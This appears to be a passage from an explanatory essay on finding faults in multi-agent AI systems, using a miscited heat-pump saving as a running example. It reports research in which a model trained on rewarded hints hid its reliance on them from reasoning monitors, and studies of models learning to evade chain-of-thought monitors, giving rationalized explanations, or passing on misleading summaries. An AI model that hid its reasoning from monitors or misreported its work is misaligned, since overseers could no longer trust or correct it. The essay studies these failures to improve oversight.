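| 1 | Lead | Instruction: find out how much schools can save with heat pumps |
| 2 | Subagent | Search terms and list of results |
| 3 | Subagent | Full text of the page about the trial |
| 4 | Subagent | Summary: in a 12-school trial, heat pumps cut heating costs by 30% |
| 5 | Lead | Report: the town would save $600,000 a year, more than the loan costs |
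| 6 | Citation agent | Link from that sentence to the page about the trial |

At 9%, the town would save $180,000 and lose $220,000 a year on the deal. Yet the report is easy to follow and its arithmetic is correct. The link leads to a real page that contains the 30% figure, so a hurried reader who clicks it will be satisfied.

Comparing step 3 with step 4 shows where the error entered, but the log doesn't show why. The subagent may have dropped the words "in the best school" while shortening the text, or the word "can" in the lead agent's instruction may have led it to look for the highest figure. Engineers could test the second explanation by changing the instruction to ask for average savings and running the task again. One new run would prove little because, according to Anthropic, agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical instructions. If the false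 figure turned up in 12 of 20 runs with the old wording and 2 of 20 with the new, the instruction probably caused the error.

All this depends on what the log records. If it leaves out step 3 and the page has since changed, nobody can tell whether the subagent misread the page or the page was wrong. Anthropic had a similar problem when users complained that its agents missed obvious information. It couldn't tell whether the searches, the sources or the tools were at fault until it added full tracing. It also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions without reading conversations, which protects users' privacy. This monitoring could show that a subagent stopped after one page, but not that a figure of 9% had become 30%.

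Some faults become visible only when someone compares the logs or reports from many runs. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, websites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs. In any one report, relying on such a site looks like an ordinary choice of source.

### Naming the agent and the step that failed

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types in three groups. The groups are poor system design, such as agents that ignore their instructions or repeat steps; breakdowns between agents, such as one withholding information that another needs; and missing or faulty checks. The heat-pump report fits at least two types, because the subagent withheld the average and the lead agent didn't verify the summary. The list helps designers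 see what to guard against, but it doesn't locate the error in a particular log.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They built a benchmark, Who&When, from the logs of 127 agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. Most of the systems were teams that an algorithm had assembled for one question. The benchmark also includes Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. For each of 184 failures, human experts named the agent responsible and the step where it made the *decisive error*.

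An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z* be 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, let τ be the original run, and let τ′ be the run after someone corrects agent *i*'s action at step *t*. The error is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

When a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark attributes the failure to the earliest one. The heat-pump report would have been correct if the lead agent had asked for average savings at step 1, if the subagent had summarised the page correctly at step 4, or if the lead agent had opened the page before it wrote step 5. The benchmark would therefore attribute the failure to the lead agent's instruction, although the subagent wrote the false sentence. This attribution is useful to an engineer who wants to improve the instructions, but not to someone deciding which agent to trust.

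The definition also allows later steps to be corrected, so, read literally, it makes almost any early slip decisive. If the subagent made a harmless spelling mistake in its search at step 2, correcting it and getting every later step right would produce a good report. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues admit that seriousness can be subjective. The three experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first labels. They spent 84.3 hours on the work, about 27 minutes per failure.

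Language models often failed to match the experts' labels. The researchers tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported an error, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step with the error. On Magentic-One's logs, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The models were those of early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

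Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the task itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a guess can identify the right agent but the wrong step. If five agents take ten turns each, random guessing finds the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts answers within a few steps of the right one. An engineer who will read that part of the log anyway loses little by starting two steps away.

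Newer benchmarks replace the experts' judgment with experiments. *ReCast* (2026) uses one called Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own, and the data may contain clues to where the errors were inserted. *BLADE* (2026) removed the information that would have revealed those positions before testing on these runs.

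*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows errors as they spread from step to step and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, on both parts of Who&When. Although methods have improved, their main weakness is still that step accuracy is markedly lower than agent accuracy, which is true of all the methods compared.

The benchmarks also don't test the hardest part of the town's problem, which is noticing that a report is wrong. They include only runs already known to have failed. *BLADE* and some of Zhang and colleagues' tests withhold the right answer from the model that looks for the error, as would usually be necessary in real use, but somebody had to know the answer to select the failed runs. Nobody in the town knows the answer, so if everyone believes the report, nobody will look for the decisive error in it.

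### Helping people read the log

Raw logs are long and tedious, so some researchers try to make them easier to use. In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with agent teams. One complained that agents carry on even when their output is clearly wrong. Another waited up to ten minutes for a whole run to finish to check one fix. The tool they built from these interviews turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and lets people comment on each output. A language model also judges every task against its goal and explains its verdict.

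Eight people then tried to repair two workflows that the researchers had set up to produce bad results, one for webpage design and one for academic writing. Each person used XAGEN for one workflow and ordinary logs with a commercial dashboard for the other. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and they liked the flowchart best.

These are opinions from a very small group, and the researchers didn't measure whether people found the right error or how long they took. They plan to measure both next. Some participants copied the judge's reasons into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback sometimes more thorough than their own. But the judge is another opaque model, and approval from people who were still looking for the error shows that its reasons are plausible, but not that they are correct.

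### When an agent gives its own reasons

The subagent could also send the lead agent an account of how it reached the figure of 30%. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can influence the answer. However, the network selects each fragment through an internal calculation, and the written reasoning need not include everything that influenced that calculation. If training rewards only good answers, it does not specifically teach the model to report how it found them.

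In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

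Researchers trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, so anyone reading that reasoning to check for cheating would have missed almost every case.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that experiments with simple hints provide limited evidence, because a model can follow such a hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made the unwanted behaviour hard enough that the models needed written steps to carry it out, which allowed monitors to detect it. Models could learn to hide the behaviour, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by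 people or repeated training against the monitor.

The two findings are compatible. The single choice of 30% over 9% was enough to spoil the town's report, but the subagent could make it without written working, so its reasoning could easily omit why it chose that figure. If it had to combine the results of 40 trials with different climates and fuel prices, it would probably have to write down the intermediate figures, and a reader could check them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long calculations and plans than about quick choices.

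*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses poker to compare agents' stated reasons with their actions. Six language models played Texas Hold'em against one another and against programs with fixed strategies. Each model generated an explanation before every move and kept a numerical profile of each opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. A rule-based program and language-model auditors checked whether each explanation fitted the move and the state of the game. They labelled one "rationalized" if it contained contradictions or implausible claims, or left out important beliefs.

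| Stage of the game | Decisions | Rationalized, according to the rules | Rationalized, according to the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Explanations were worst where most was at stake. The language-model auditors rejected 77% of those for high-risk moves, compared with 38% for the rest.

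However, the label "rationalized" can also apply to faithful explanations. Suppose an agent miscalculates its chances, bets because of the mistake and reports the mistaken figure. Its explanation is faithful, but an auditor who compares it with the true odds may call it rationalized. The audit measures whether the reasons make sense in the game, not whether they produced the move.

A further experiment came closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers changed only one number in an agent's profile of its opponent. If the agent used its beliefs about the opponent, its moves should change. When they changed the aggressiveness score, about 25% of moves differed from the recorded ones, on average across the six models. But about 25% also differed when they reran the same decisions without changing anything.

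Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of the changes distinguishes the two cases, because about 89% of decisions were consistent with what the new belief would suggest. Their figures for individual models make this less convincing. Grok-3-mini gave up its hand slightly less often both when its opponent looked more aggressive (by 1.0 percentage point) and when its opponent looked less aggressive (by 1.2 points). Opposite changes in a belief should seldom have the same effect, so it is doubtful how far this model acted on the beliefs it reported.

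Like the synthesizer in Gilpin's design for cars, a lead agent that receives two conflicting summaries, each with reasons, may pick the wrong one because it sounds more persuasive.

### Delegating only what someone can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for deciding what an agent should delegate, to whom and on what terms. It would have agents rely less on one another's reasons and more on checks of the results. An agent should consider how much harm a failure could do, whether it could be undone, how much private information the task requires, and how easily someone can verify the result. The agent should do short, low-stakes and predictable tasks itself, because arranging and checking the delegation would take more effort than the task is worth. Irreversible actions, such as financial trades, need tighter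 limits on the agent's authority and, where appropriate, a person's approval.

Their central rule, *contract-first decomposition*, is that an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps dividing the task until every piece can be verified by an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof.

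"Find out how much schools can save" fails this test. The lead agent could instead ask for the exact sentence that gives the average saving in each trial, with a link, and calculate the result itself. A program can confirm that the sentence is on the page. The rule would have prevented the error here, because the handover would have contained the 9% figure.

It would not help if the subagent had overlooked a larger trial with the opposite result, because omissions are as hard to check for here as in any other summary. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that open-ended research is hard to verify and requires either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. A strict version of their rule would forbid much of the research that Anthropic's system does.

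For results that the delegating agent can't inspect itself, the paper suggests outside auditors, cryptographic proofs or a vote among several agents. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular program produced the summary from that page, but the summary would still give the wrong saving. A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If three independent checkers are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. The paper warns of this danger in discussing agents' dependence on a small number of models.

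Longer chains of agents need a different arrangement. Suppose the town's assistant, A, hires agent B, which hires agent C to read about the trial. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists. Under the proposal, B checks C's work and signs a report on it, which might include a quality score such as 0.87. B sends the report to A with its own results. A has to verify both B's work and B's ability to verify the work of others. An outside body could certify that ability.

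The signature proves that B vouched for C's work and that nobody has altered the report since, but not that the work deserved 0.87. If B checked only that C had supplied a summary with a working link, the false figure would pass up the chain with a valid signature at every stage. Errors can also grow along a chain, as they did among the hiring tool's suppliers.

Responsibility follows the contracts, so if B's subcontractor C makes a mistake that causes A a loss, A holds B liable, and B can seek compensation from C. In very long chains, the person at the start can't reasonably inspect every agent, so Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person for new authority. They also warn against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they can't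 control.

The advantage of this scheme is that A can recover its loss just by showing that B failed to deliver what the contract promised, without knowing how the error arose. B then has the difficult task of showing that C made the mistake. If B gave C a vague instruction, the two would dispute which error was decisive. Automatic methods were not accurate enough on Who&When for B to rely on them, so B would need a person to go through the log.

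The framework is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments with it. Some of its components, such as digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, already exist. Tomašev and colleagues compared the framework with four existing standards for connecting agents and found gaps in each. Under A2A, Google's standard for exchanging tasks, an agent can mark a task as completed and the other side accepts this without further verification. The researchers suggest adding a field that specifies what evidence must come with the work. An agent that couldn't supply the evidence would have to decline the job. Because checks take time and money, agents that compete on price would have an incentive to skip them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for compulsory minimum checks on tasks such as financial transactions.

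### Good explanations of the parts

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, a paper from the Vector Institute in Canada, that even if every agent explained its work faithfully, the explanations might not account for the final report. They imagine an engineer trying to find out why a system failed, using a heat map of the image it looked at, a set of weights for the words it read and a log of the tools it used. These have no common unit. The bank and the scoring firm could multiply to convert points of score into points of output, but no multiplier converts a patch of a heat map into a search query.

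A mistake at one step may narrow the choices two steps later and cause a visible failure only several steps after that, so an explanation of any single step can be correct without showing how the whole sequence went wrong. In a busy service, the agents also handle many requests at once, so the engineer has to work out which of thousands of explanations belong to the request that failed.

Zhu and colleagues add that SHAP doesn't suit such systems, because it relies on combinations in which some parts are missing. An agent team without its search tool usually produces nothing useful. Shapley values still exist in that situation, but an engineer learns very little from them. If a report requires a searcher, a summarizer and a writer, and fails without any one of them, each gets one third of the credit, regardless of which is most prone to error.

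Replacing a part works better than removing it. An engineer could put the correct figure of 9% into the subagent's summary, leave everything before it unchanged and have the lead agent write the report again. If the report now advises against the loan, the incorrect figure in the summary led to the earlier advice. This resembles an intervention on a concept, and it requires no common unit because the engineer looks only at the final advice. It requires several runs to allow for chance, and someone who knows the correct figure. It is also risky when the agents take actions as well as write, since a second run might resend emails or repeat orders.

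The paper reports no experiment that compares explanations of parts with explanations of whole systems. It proposes judging explanations more by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures than by how accurately they describe a model's internals. That standard is sensible for an engineer who maintains the system but less suitable for someone affected by a particular decision, because an explanation that usually helps to find faults may still be false in her case.

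Some failures arise even when no subagent makes a mistake. Suppose the lead agent asks one subagent how many schools in the east of the town have old boilers and another how many primary schools do. They correctly answer 25 and 20, and both can show how they counted. The lead agent adds the numbers and reports 45 schools, but ten are primary schools in the east and were counted twice, so the true total is 35. Neither subagent had any reason to mention the overlap. Merry and colleagues require a supported claim for every join between parts, which would have exposed the error because nobody could have supported the claim that no school was in both groups.
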